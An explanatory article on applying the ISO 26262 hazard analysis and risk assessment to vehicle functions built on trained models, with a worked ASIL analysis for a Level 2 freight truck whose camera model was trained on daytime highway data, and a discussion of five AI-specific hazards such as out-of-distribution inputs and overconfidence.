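# AI-specific hazards in automotive hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA)

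## How a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 works, and what a trained model changes

Carmakers and their suppliers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in the design of an electronic vehicle function to establish what harm it could do if it went wrong and how rigorously they must develop it. The procedure is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, first published in 2011. Functional safety here means only the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard grew out of work on airbags, stability control and emergency brake assistance in cars driven by humans. Many driving functions now rely on software trained on examples to detect lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and that software goes through the same procedure.

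ISO 26262 is not law in the United States or the European Union, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes it as having indirect legal weight. In Germany, for example, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that it could not have prevented or detected given the state of technology, and the standard counts as a more or less complete record of that state. Part 3 of the standard, which contains the HARA, has had two editions. The first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and ISO lists it as due for revision. Both editions exclude nominal performance, meaning how well a function works when nothing in it has failed.

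Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, for confidentiality reasons, according to Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, presents an analysis of a driverless vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives a fuller public example. Lane centring continuously steers a car towards the middle of its lane, and it is simple enough to follow through every step of the analysis.

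### From the item to its hazards

The analysis begins with the item, the vehicle-level function or system under study. The item definition must state the function's purpose and operating modes, operational and environmental constraints, applicable laws, the boundary with other systems, and any known failure modes. The detailed design does not have to be finished at this stage, because the ratings depend on how the function behaves as part of the vehicle.

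Becker and colleagues included in their item the lane sensors, the control module, the driver-monitoring sensors, and the switches and displays. They left the steering and brakes, which carry out the commands, to companion studies. They also excluded sensing failures not caused by an electronic malfunction, giving perception failures and poor lighting as examples, and noted that such hazards need a separate analysis.

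The analysts next identify possible malfunctions. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a method for this. One common choice is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts check each function of the item against a short list of guide words, each naming a way the function could depart from its design intent. Becker and colleagues used seven: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. For example, one function calculates how much steering torque will bring the car back to its path. Under "loss of function", there is no calculation and the car drifts. Under "more than intended", too much torque pushes the car out on the other side. Under "locked function", the torque stays the same wherever the car is.

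The exercise identified 153 malfunctions across 24 functions, and 113 of them could lead to danger at the vehicle level. These 113 fall under five hazards: the car leaves its lane because the system steers too little, the car leaves its lane because the system steers too much, the system cuts out without warning, control passes badly between system and driver, or the system interferes with another vehicle system. A second method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the commands a controller could give or omit at the wrong moment, and it led to nearly the same five. The analysts did not regard their list of malfunctions as exhaustive, since it depends on how they defined the item and interpreted the guide words.

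Analysts rate a hazard only in combination with a driving situation in which it can cause harm. This combination is called a hazardous event. Leaving the lane at walking pace on an empty road may hurt nobody, but doing so at 120 km/h beside a concrete pillar may kill someone. For lane centring, the analysts built 48 situations from four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is carrying out a manoeuvre, and whether pedestrians are present. They did not include light or weather as variables. Stolte and colleagues add a condition, important for automated vehicles, that the analyst must describe the situation objectively, from outside, whereas each road user acts on a subjective picture of it.

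### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity (S) is how bad the injuries would be, exposure (E) is how common the driving situation is, and controllability (C) is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
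| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: 99% of drivers or more avert the harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% of drivers avert it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% avert it |
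| 4 | (no such class) | High probability: over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The percentages come from non-binding guidance in an annex to the standard. The annex also gives severity thresholds based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade individual injuries from 1 to 6. An event belongs in S3 if the chance of an injury of grade 5 or 6 exceeds 10%. It belongs in S2 if it falls below that threshold but the chance of an injury of grade 3 or higher exceeds 10%. Adjacent exposure classes differ by a factor of ten, as do adjacent controllability classes.

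That still leaves a lot to judgement. Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee, in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, point out that the text for C2 refers to 90% of drivers who are "usually" able to avoid harm, without specifying which drivers or how often "usually" is. They also note that exposure to black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba. A fixed route raises the same difficulty. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) found no guidance in the standard for a condition such as a railway crossing, which is rare for cars in general but frequent for a city bus whose route crosses the tracks. For exposure, the German carmakers' association, the VDA, at least has a catalogue of common situations, which *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) refers to. Stolte and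 colleagues had some traffic data for exposure, but they based their severity and controllability ratings on the opinion of the participating experts.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). An event that needs no ASIL is labeled QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

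| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The bottom row covers a possibly fatal event (S3) in a situation that fills more than a tenth of driving time (E4). It gives ASIL D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avert the harm (C3) and ASIL C if between 90% and 99% could (C2). Schildbach describes a shortcut that reproduces the whole table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, and so is any event with a zero among its ratings. A one-class change in any rating therefore changes the result by one letter,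 so a one-class change in the judgement about drivers has the same effect as a tenfold difference in how common a situation is. A deadly event can also get no ASIL if it is rare enough and easy enough to control.

The table has no rating for how likely the malfunction is. In a HARA, analysts assume that the malfunction happens and then assess its consequences. Exposure measures the chance of being in a situation that would be dangerous if it were "coincident with the failure mode under analysis", in the wording of ISO 26262 that *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes. It does not include the chance of the failure itself. For the same reason, analysts rate the item as though it had no internal safety mechanisms, so a backup sensor does not lower the ASIL of the failure it guards against, even if it makes that failure much rarer.

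The likelihood of a failure is not an input to the ASIL, because the ASIL determines how improbable the failure has to become. Target failure rates appear only later in development. Schildbach gives the permissible rate of dangerous random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours of operation for ASIL D, and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C. Software has no comparable figure, since code does not wear out or break at random. Instead, a higher ASIL requires stricter methods for specifying, writing and testing the code.

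### Safety goals

A HARA ends with a set of safety goals, the top-level requirements that the rest of the development has to meet. A safety goal specifies a result but not the technical means of achieving it. For the hazard of too little steering, Becker and colleagues set the goal of preventing insufficient lateral adjustment that makes the car leave its lane or the road while the system is on. The goal takes the highest ASIL that the hazard received in any driving situation, and the requirements engineers later derive from it for sensors, software and actuators inherit that level.

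Becker and colleagues rated the same hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D, for a driver who has stopped paying attention on a divided highway at high speed. For a driver who stays engaged, they rated the hazard as a whole ASIL B. The hardware, software and road are the same in both cases, so the two-level difference comes from the assumption about the driver.

The item definition also affects the result. Stolte and colleagues repeated the procedure several times. At first, the goal of keeping their roadworks vehicle on the hard shoulder gave a high ASIL to everything involved, from the cameras to the steering. They then split the hazard in two. Steering beyond a fixed maximum angle kept ASIL D, while steering off course within that angle dropped to ASIL B because the vehicle would drift into the traffic lane slowly enough for other motorists to react. They rated detecting obstacles in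 the vehicle's path as QM, reasoning that people can generally deal with something moving at 12 km/h. This left a safety-relevant perception task without an ASIL, and the rating would not hold at higher speeds.

### Driver assistance, driverless operation and three standards

Who is considered able to control a hazardous event depends on how the vehicle and its user divide the driving. The usual scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over immediately if something goes wrong. Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control is a typical example. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021) examines trucks that follow one another closely under automatic control. It covers one Level 1 and one Level 2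 concept, both of which rely on a driver who is fully attentive at all times. At Level 3 the user may look away but must stay ready to take over. At Level 4 the system does all the driving and brings the vehicle to a safe condition when it cannot continue, so nobody on board needs to be ready to take over.

A Level 4 driving function, unlike a Level 5 one, is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD can specify road types, speeds, weather, times of day and the state of the system's own sensors. Functions at Levels 1 to 3 also have ODDs, but a driver is still available if the vehicle leaves them.

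The controllability rating is hard to apply to driverless operation. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on this in the 2011 edition and assigned C3, the worst class, to every Level 4 and Level 5 case. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a rating that assumes an attentive driver cannot apply directly where there is none. The definition does count everyone involved, so a pedestrian who jumps aside or a motorist who brakes can still improve the rating, as happened with the roadworks vehicle, but this helps a driverless car little in fast traffic. With controllability fixed at C3, the other two columns of the ASIL table no longer apply, and analysts can reach a lower ASIL only through milder injuries or rarer situations. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) had already concluded that some systems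 would move to higher ASILs as drivers became less available.

Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, now cover this area. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published for automation from Level 1 to Level 5, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning dangers that come from a system's limits rather than from a fault. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The system's limited accuracy in telling objects apart is a functional insufficiency, and a triggering condition in the scene has exposed it. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers and explicitly includes the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence.

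The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It adapts and extends the rules of both older standards for the parts of a vehicle that use AI, with chapters on datasets, testing, monitoring in operation and safety requirements for AI systems. It does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which remain vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a standard for the particular application.

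### What a trained model changes

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. If a braking function must act when the distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold, a line of code makes that comparison, and a reviewer can trace it to a requirement. When the function misbehaves, either the requirement was wrong or the code doesn't follow it.

Nobody writes down the rule by which a trained model recognises a pedestrian. Developers collect examples, each an input x (say a camera image) with its correct answer y, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ, often many millions of numbers, until the average error over the n examples is small:

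L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here f(x; θ) is the model's answer to an input x, and ℓ measures how far that answer is from the correct one. Two features of the formula matter for safety. It includes only the collected examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to inputs unlike them. It is also an average, so if one example in a hundred shows a road at night, a model can do badly at night while its overall score stays excellent.

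The resulting errors differ from the failures HARA was designed to address. The same parameters that give the right answer at noon give the wrong one at dusk, even though every component works as built. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) traces the safety concerns to the opacity and statistical nature of AI algorithms. Schildbach lists machine learning among the techniques for which safety goals are hard to enforce or verify. All vehicles that run the same model also share its weaknesses.

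Errors of this kind also cluster in particular situations, which affects the exposure rating. A situation that takes up 5% of driving time is rated E3, which makes the ASIL one level lower than it would be at E4. The lower rating makes sense for a fault that occurs at a random moment, since only one such fault in twenty would fall within that situation. But if a model errs a hundred times as often in that situation as elsewhere, the ratio of errors inside it to errors outside it is 0.05 × 100 = 5 to 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so about 84% of all errors happen in that 5% of driving. One use of "exposure" in ISO 21448 is closer to this case and refers to the probability of encountering triggering conditions while the function is in operation.

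Five AI-specific hazards interfere with different steps of the procedure. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the data on which a model was trained. For example, a freight truck whose model was trained on daytime highway driving might encounter an unlit rural road. Such inputs undermine both the list of driving situations and the exposure rating that analysts assign to each one, because speed, road type and pedestrians may not capture the differences that affect the model.

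A misjudged operational state is the system's wrong estimate of where the vehicle is, what it is doing, in what conditions, and who is driving. The item definition sets modes and limits on the assumption that the system can correctly identify which of them apply. The HARA describes the situation from outside the system, but the function acts on the system's estimate of it. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving function that switches on because its perception software wrongly places the vehicle inside the ODD, and the driver then lets go of the wheel.

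A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds the rate at which it is right. If it assigns 95% confidence to each of a thousand detections and 800 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Overconfidence first matters in the search for malfunctions, because one of the 24 lane-centring functions was to switch the system off when perception is inadequate, and an inflated confidence score can prevent that shutdown. It also reduces controllability, because a driver who gets no warning has less time to respond.

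Training-data imbalance means that some conditions or objects are far rarer in the training data than in use. Unlike an OOD input, the rare case is present in the data, but it has little weight in the average error that training minimises. The exposure rating is most at risk, because it reflects how often a situation occurs on the road, regardless of how many examples of it the model was trained on. Severity can also be affected if the rare examples are of the people a collision would hurt most, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists.

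Over-reliance occurs when a driver trusts a system more than its reliability warrants and supervises it too little. ISO 21448 treats this as a form of misuse and notes that it can come from the driver's overconfidence in the system's performance. Its example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 highway assistant with known perception problems is driving. Sleep does not cause the system's error, but it makes the error harder to control, so a controllability rating of C1 or C2 that assumes a watchful driver no longer holds.

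## A worked hazard analysis for a freight truck trained on daytime highway data

This example uses a hypothetical tractor unit pulling a loaded semi-trailer. Its Level 2 system brakes for obstacles and keeps the truck in its lane. A trained model finds vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in images from a forward camera. Nearly all of its training images show highways in daylight, but the haulage company now also runs the truck at night, in rain and on urban roads. The ratings are illustrative, though several follow published analyses.

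Plus (2026), a developer of self-driving software for trucks, gives a similar example in which an autonomous truck stops unexpectedly for a shadow while a car follows close behind, although nothing in the truck has failed. Plus lists unusual lighting, non-standard signs and road debris among the conditions that can expose a limit in a camera system.

### Defining the item

The item consists of the camera, the model, the software that turns detections into braking and steering commands, and the driver warnings. The brakes and the steering gear are outside it, as they were in the lane-centring study by Becker and colleagues. The system can brake at up to 5 m/s².

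The developers intended the truck for daytime highway driving, but the company has since widened its use without changing the hardware or software. An analyst working from the original operating limits would not list any night-time situations, so the HARA has to start from the roads and hours the truck will actually drive.

Trucks change use more often than cars do. In *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles*, Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape (2020) interviewed ten industry organisations for NHTSA and found that a truck is often put to several uses over its life. An operator may run it on long-distance routes for some years and then sell it for regional haulage, and its total service life can reach 14 to 20 years. A model trained for the first use may well end up driving the truck on different roads in the second.

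Carmakers usually specify their components in detail, but truck suppliers often design a product without a particular vehicle in mind and sell it to several manufacturers. The supplier documents its assumptions about how the component will be used, and the truck maker has to check them against the actual vehicle. For a model that processes camera images, those assumptions should include the make-up of the training data. If the documents list only the sensor's range and resolution, the truck maker can't tell that the training data included almost no night driving.

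The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 provides for such differences. It covers trailers and semi-trailers, and its HARA chapter has a clause on managing the many variants of trucks and buses. Kellom and colleagues, who did their research while the edition was still a draft, expected it to add truck and bus examples to help analysts assign the three ratings. They also expected it to exclude vocational equipment, which a body builder mounts on the chassis, such as cranes and mixers.

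Load and trailers also add driving situations that a car doesn't have. Embitel's *ISO 26262 functional safety compliance for trucks and buses* gives the example of a tractor driving without its trailer, which puts less load on the axle and can make the vehicle less stable. The centre of gravity also moves as the trailer goes from empty to full. The analysis below assumes the truck is loaded.

### How far the truck needs to stop

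Suppose the truck is travelling at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h, or 65 mph) on a flat, dry road towards a stationary car. Half a second passes between detection and full braking, and the truck then slows at a constant 5 m/s². With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the braking rate, the stopping distance is:

v·t + v² / (2a) = 29 × 0.5 + 29² / (2 × 5) = 14.5 + 84.1 ≈ 99 m

A model that detects the car at 150 m leaves plenty of room. Suppose that in the dark it first detects the car at 60 m. The truck uses up 14.5 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 45.5 m, and its speed on reaching the car is:

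√(29² − 2 × 5 × 45.5) = √386 ≈ 20 m/s

That is about 71 km/h, with nearly half of the truck's kinetic energy still to lose.

The braking rate is open to question. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati et al., 2022), an analysis of truck platooning by engineers from Daimler, Iveco, Scania and other organisations, also assumes at least 5 m/s². The figure comes from a European directive on roadworthiness tests, where it is the lowest braking performance a truck may legally show on a dry, level, high-friction surface. It is therefore a sensible minimum for a well-kept truck in good weather, but it isn't a measurement of loaded trucks on the road, and the real figure could be lower in rain.

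| Braking rate | Distance to stop from 29 m/s | Speed on hitting a car first detected at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 135 m | 23 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 99 m | 20 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 67 m | 11 m/s |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice. Stopping within the remaining 45.5 m would take more than 9 m/s², and Pezzano and colleagues treat 8 m/s² as full braking. A lower speed of 90 km/h, used in most of their highway cases, helps but doesn't prevent the collision. The truck then needs 75 m to stop and hits the car at about 12 m/s. How early the model detects the car matters most.

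The driver also needs enough distance to react and brake. Pezzano and colleagues allow 1.55 seconds for an average attentive driver to react. The truck covers 45 m in that time and needs another 84 m to stop, so the driver has to start reacting about 129 m from the stopped car. The system, with its shorter delay, could still stop the truck from 99 m. A driver who starts reacting only at 99 m, after waiting to see whether the system will brake, hits the car at about 17 m/s. The driver may be able to steer around the car, but a loaded trailer and traffic alongside make that harder.

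### The ordinary analysis

The ordinary analysis covers faults in the item, such as a loose camera connector or a programming error. The three hazards are missed braking (too little, too late or none), unintended braking, and lane departure.

| Hazard | Driving situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed braking | Highway by day, traffic ahead slows or stops | S3: a loaded truck hits a car at high speed | E4: happens on nearly every trip | C2: an alert driver can usually brake in time | C |
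| Missed braking | Unlit highway at night, traffic ahead slows or stops | S3: as by day | E3, disputed: E4 if night driving exceeds a tenth of the total | C3: the driver also sees the obstacle late | C, disputed: D |
| Missed braking | Urban street at 14 m/s, a pedestrian crosses | S3: a truck hits a person on foot | E4: most deliveries begin or end in a built-up area | C2: the driver is ready to brake and the pedestrian may step back | C |
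| Unintended braking | Highway, a car one second behind | S3: the car runs into the trailer | E4: a normal gap in traffic | C2: the car has to brake at about 6.2 m/s² | C |
| Unintended braking | Highway, a car 0.7 seconds behind | S3: as above | E3: fewer drivers follow this closely | C2: the car has to brake at about 7.1 m/s² | B |
| Lane departure | Highway by day, a vehicle alongside | S3: side impact at high speed | E4: ordinary highway driving | C2: an alert driver can steer back | C |
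| Lane departure | Wet bend at speed with a full trailer | S3: collision or overturning | E3: rain for part of the year | C3, disputed: C2 if a gentle correction is enough | C, disputed: B |
| Lane departure | Traffic jam at 3 m/s | S1: a scrape between slow vehicles | E3: a regular but limited part of driving | C1: nearly every driver can correct it | QM |

The analysis leads to three safety goals. The system must not let the truck hit a vehicle or person ahead by braking too little, too late or not at all. It must not brake hard without cause. It must not steer the truck out of its lane or let it drift out. All three goals are ASIL C on the undisputed ratings, but the first becomes ASIL D if exposure to unlit highways at night is rated E4.

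The controllability ratings for unintended braking depend on the driver behind. Pezzano and colleagues rate the braking required of that driver as C0 up to 3 m/s², C1 up to 5, C2 up to 8, and C3 beyond that. The table applies this scale to the braking that the following car needs after a reaction time of 1.55 seconds. The closer car gets the lower ASIL because close following is less common and the harder braking still falls within C2. The platooning study also gives a lower rating to closer following, with ASIL B for a gap of a second or more and ASIL A for a shorter one.

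Pezzano and colleagues' ratings are lower than those in the table because their platooning function can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². If the freight truck's system had the same cap, a car following one second behind would need to brake at only about 4 m/s², which is rated C1 and lowers the ASIL from C to B. But the truck would then need 135 m to stop, and it would hit the stopped car ahead at 23 m/s instead of 20 m/s unless the driver braked harder. The cap would also have to be enforced reliably, a task Pezzano and colleagues assign to the braking system at ASIL D.

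The ASIL also depends on how narrowly the analyst describes the situation. "Traffic ahead slows or stops at night" is fairly common, while "a broken-down car without lights stands in the lane" might rate only E1 or E2. The second description fits the 60 m calculation more closely, and it would lower the ASIL by one or more levels.

### How much trucks drive at night

The disputed exposure rating in the second row depends on whether a truck spends more than a tenth of its operating time driving at night. Pezzano and colleagues followed the VDA catalogue and rated highway driving in darkness E3, which is arguably too low for freight.

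Crash records suggest a larger share. According to FMCSA, the US regulator for trucks and buses, 36.0% of fatal crashes and 22.2% of injury crashes involving large trucks happen between 6 pm and 6 am. These are shares of crashes, not driving time, and night driving may be more dangerous. If night driving made up only a tenth of driving time, injury crashes would have to be about 2.6 times as frequent per hour at night as by day, and fatal crashes about five times as frequent. Darkness and tiredness could conceivably account for that, so the figures make E4 likely but don't prove it. The 6 pm to 6 am window also doesn't match darkness exactly, since summer evenings are light.

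Direct measurements of truck driving by hour of the day are scarcer. UMTRI (1998), a report from the University of Michigan's transport research institute on proposed changes to drivers' working hours, had to rely on older mileage data to compare the risk of day and night travel.

*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract for 30 autonomous trucks to haul sand in the Permian Basin for more than 20 hours a day. A truck that runs 20 hours a day spends at least 8 of them between 6 pm and 6 am, or 40% of its operating time, which is well above the threshold for E4.

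Road type is better documented. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2012* reports that combination trucks drove 48.3% of their 2010 miles on Interstate highways and 51.7% on other roads. Both shares are far above the threshold for E4. The 51.7% includes rural roads and other highways as well as city streets, so it doesn't establish how much urban driving trucks do. But a model trained mainly on highways like the Interstates could drive about half its miles on other kinds of road.

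ISO 26262 also allows analysts to rate exposure by how often a situation occurs instead of how long it lasts. On that scale, E2 means a few times a year for most drivers, E3 once a month or more, and E4 almost every drive. Pezzano and colleagues use duration when a fault occurs during the situation, and frequency when the fault is already present and the situation triggers its effect. The choice can change the exposure class, as with a lane change at medium speed, which is E3 by duration and E4 by frequency.

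A weakness in a trained model is present from the day of release, so the frequency scale seems the better fit. It also gives trucks higher ratings than cars. Kellom and colleagues put a heavy truck's annual distance at 100,000 to 200,000 miles, and a car's at about 150,000 miles over eight years. A truck that covers 150,000 miles a year drives about eight times as far as the car. On the same mix of roads, a situation that the car meets three times a year would occur twice a month for the truck, and its rating would rise from E2 to E3, whereas the duration scale would rate it the same for both vehicles.

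### Adding the five AI-specific hazards

ISO 26262 has no separate step for a trained model's errors. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists several adaptations of HARA to automated driving and refers to a broad survey of risk methods not explicitly focused on AI. The table below shows one way to add such errors. Each row gives an example for the truck and the rating or assumption it puts in doubt. Safety engineers disagree on whether these errors should affect a HARA at all, so all the results in the last column are disputed.

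| AI-specific hazard | Example on the truck | Rating or assumption in doubt | Disputed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | On an unlit rural road, the model first detects a stopped car at 60 m | Exposure, and a list of situations based on speed and road type | E3 or E4, so ASIL C or D |
| Misjudged operational state | The truck is on an urban road beside a highway, but the system places it on the highway and stays on | The operating limits in the item definition | Pedestrian event left out, or ASIL C |
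| Overconfidence | The model reports an empty lane with 97% confidence when a car is standing in it, and no warning sounds | Controllability | C2 or C3, so ASIL C or D |
| Training-data imbalance | Few training images show pedestrians at night, and the model misses more of them | Exposure, which reflects time on the road and not where errors fall | For an urban street at night, E3 or E4, so ASIL B or C |
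| Over-reliance | Late in a long shift, the driver looks away from the road | Controllability | C2 or C3, so ASIL C or D |

The row for a misjudged operational state differs from the others because it can change which events the HARA contains. If the company kept the original limits and had the system switch itself off at night and in towns, the analysts could drop the night and urban events, and the analysis would look much more favourable. But if the system misjudges its operational state and stays on, the truck will be driving in situations that no safety goal covers, because the analysts dropped them.

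Darkness can be a case of out-of-distribution input or of training-data imbalance, and in practice the two differ by degree. The distinction affects the remedy more than the hazard's rating. If the training set has a few hundred images of unlit rural roads among several million, the developers can at least measure performance on them separately, but if it has none, they may not know that anything is missing.

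Overconfidence and over-reliance both cast doubt on the C2 rating for missed braking on the highway by day. If fewer than 90% of drivers avert the collision, the rating becomes C3, which raises the hazard from ASIL C to ASIL D. In the earlier calculation, a driver had to start reacting 129 m from the stopped car, about 4.4 seconds before reaching it. If more than one driver in ten waits for the system to brake first, or is looking elsewhere during those seconds, C2 is no longer justified unless some of them steer clear.

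Long shifts make that more of a concern for trucks than for cars. Lu and colleagues collected 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026 and attributed 31 to the truck driver. In several of them, a tired or inattentive driver failed to respond to slowed or stopped traffic, often after many hours at the wheel. The sample comes from official investigations and news reports, so it doesn't measure how common such lapses are, and the crashes don't test Level 2 systems. They do show that truck drivers themselves sometimes fail to brake for a stationary queue, which is the first event in the table.

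### With and without a driver

If the truck had no driver, the controllability ratings that depend on one would rise to C3. Missed braking on the highway by day, missed braking for a pedestrian in town, and lane departure beside another vehicle would all rise from ASIL C to ASIL D. Drifting in a traffic jam would rise from QM to ASIL A. The rating for unintended braking need not change, because it is the driver of the car behind who has to react.

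Pezzano and colleagues analysed two platoon arrangements, one in which every truck has a driver responsible for the driving and one in which only the leading truck does.

| | Driver in every truck | Driverless following trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of malfunction and situation | 43 | 208 |
| Safety goals with an ASIL | 1 | 16 |
| Highest ASIL | B | D, for 10 of the 16 goals |
| Smallest time gap between trucks | 1.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

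The driver accounts for only part of this large difference. The analysis with drivers was meant to make a three-hour public demonstration safe, with trained experts at the wheel. It assumed that every truck had a working automatic emergency braking system independent of the platooning function, so it rated a truck's failure to brake for the one ahead as S0 (no injuries). The study calculated that without emergency braking, collisions would occur at 41 to 82 km/h.

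The analysis can't rely on the same assumption for the freight truck. If the truck's emergency braking uses the same camera model, or another one trained on similar images, it may fail to detect the stopped car for the same reason. An independent radar would better justify a lower rating if it responds to stationary cars and is outside the item, since the HARA doesn't take into account safety mechanisms inside the item.

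Unintended braking also rose from ASIL B to D between the two analyses, although a human drives the car behind in both. For trucks with drivers, the study capped braking at 3.5 m/s² and rated the event C1 for controllability. For driverless trucks, it rated the event C3, on the grounds that the following driver doesn't expect the truck to slow down and may have to swerve. The same reasoning would apply to a truck with a driver. A fair comparison would hold the braking limit constant and would probably show a smaller rise.

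### A comparison with driverless delivery vans

Hazard analysis gives quite different results for a slower vehicle in a closed area. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) covers driverless delivery vans that move between loading docks, chargers and washing bays. Sensors around the depot track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van its path. The analysis follows the method of Stolte and colleagues, with four of the seven guide words from the lane-centring study. It identifies eight causes of danger, from lost braking to faulty predictions of movement, all of which lead to a collision with a pedestrian.

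None of these cases has a driver at the wheel, yet the ratings range only from QM to ASIL C. The safety goal that the depot's sensors detect obstacles is rated QM below 10 mph if people are kept out of the vans' area. At 10 to 25 mph, it is rated ASIL A with the same restriction and ASIL C if pedestrians can walk anywhere. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend starting with slow vans in restricted areas. The lower rating comes from restricting how the vans are used and doesn't imply that the sensors detect people any better.

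The analysis doesn't vary light or weather, and it describes the sensing failure as a loss that leaves the system unable to detect obstacles. A detector that works by day but misses one person in ten at dusk doesn't fit that description easily. One of the requirements also contains an arithmetic error. It says a van must stop if its link to the depot breaks for more than three seconds, on the assumption that a van going 15 mph covers 10 m, the range of its own sensors, in that time. It actually covers 20 m, so the limit would have to be about 1.5 seconds.

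The freight company could try the same approach and confine its truck to highways in daylight. That would remove the night and urban events from the HARA, but no barrier keeps a truck on the highway. A clock, a digital map or the driver would have to enforce the restriction, because the camera model was trained on too little data from the excluded conditions to recognize them reliably.

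## The case for keeping AI errors out of the HARA

Some safety engineers would leave the five AI-specific hazards out of the freight truck's HARA. In their view, a hazard is something the vehicle does, such as failing to brake for a stopped car, and a model's error is only one possible cause of it. They would use the HARA to identify and rate the behaviour, then use separate analyses to look for its causes, such as a loose camera connector or a training set with almost no night driving.

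Leaving AI errors out of the HARA fits the way the ratings work. If a truck fails to brake for a stopped car, the people in the car suffer the same injuries whatever the cause, so the cause doesn't change the severity. A model that errs far more often than a connector comes loose doesn't raise the ASIL either, because the likelihood of the failure isn't an input. The HARA also comes before the detailed design. If the truck maker later adds a radar or retrains the model, "missed braking" stays on the list of hazards, whereas "out-of-distribution image" might have to come off.

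Controllability is harder to separate from the cause, because a loose connector would probably set off a warning while an overconfident model gives none. But "fails to brake, with no warning" still describes behaviour, so analysts can rate it separately from "fails to brake after a warning" and leave the cause open. The lane-centring study similarly listed cutting out without warning as a hazard.

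A few behaviours can also have many causes. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) analysed a Level 3 highway system for NHTSA, using an early version of ISO 21448. The analysis identified four vehicle-level hazards: the vehicle leaves its lane or the road, moves into an occupied space, gets stuck between lanes, or interferes with a more important safety system. It also identified 81 potential triggering events, 59 from limits of the system and 22 from foreseeable misuse. In one, lane markings are missing and the system follows a car ahead that is swerving.

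Rating all 81 AI errors in ten driving situations would take 810 entries, compared with 40 for the four hazards. The list of hazards is short partly because the analysts defined them broadly, so its shortness shows that the approach is manageable but not that it is complete.

### Open-world risk and AI-specific risk

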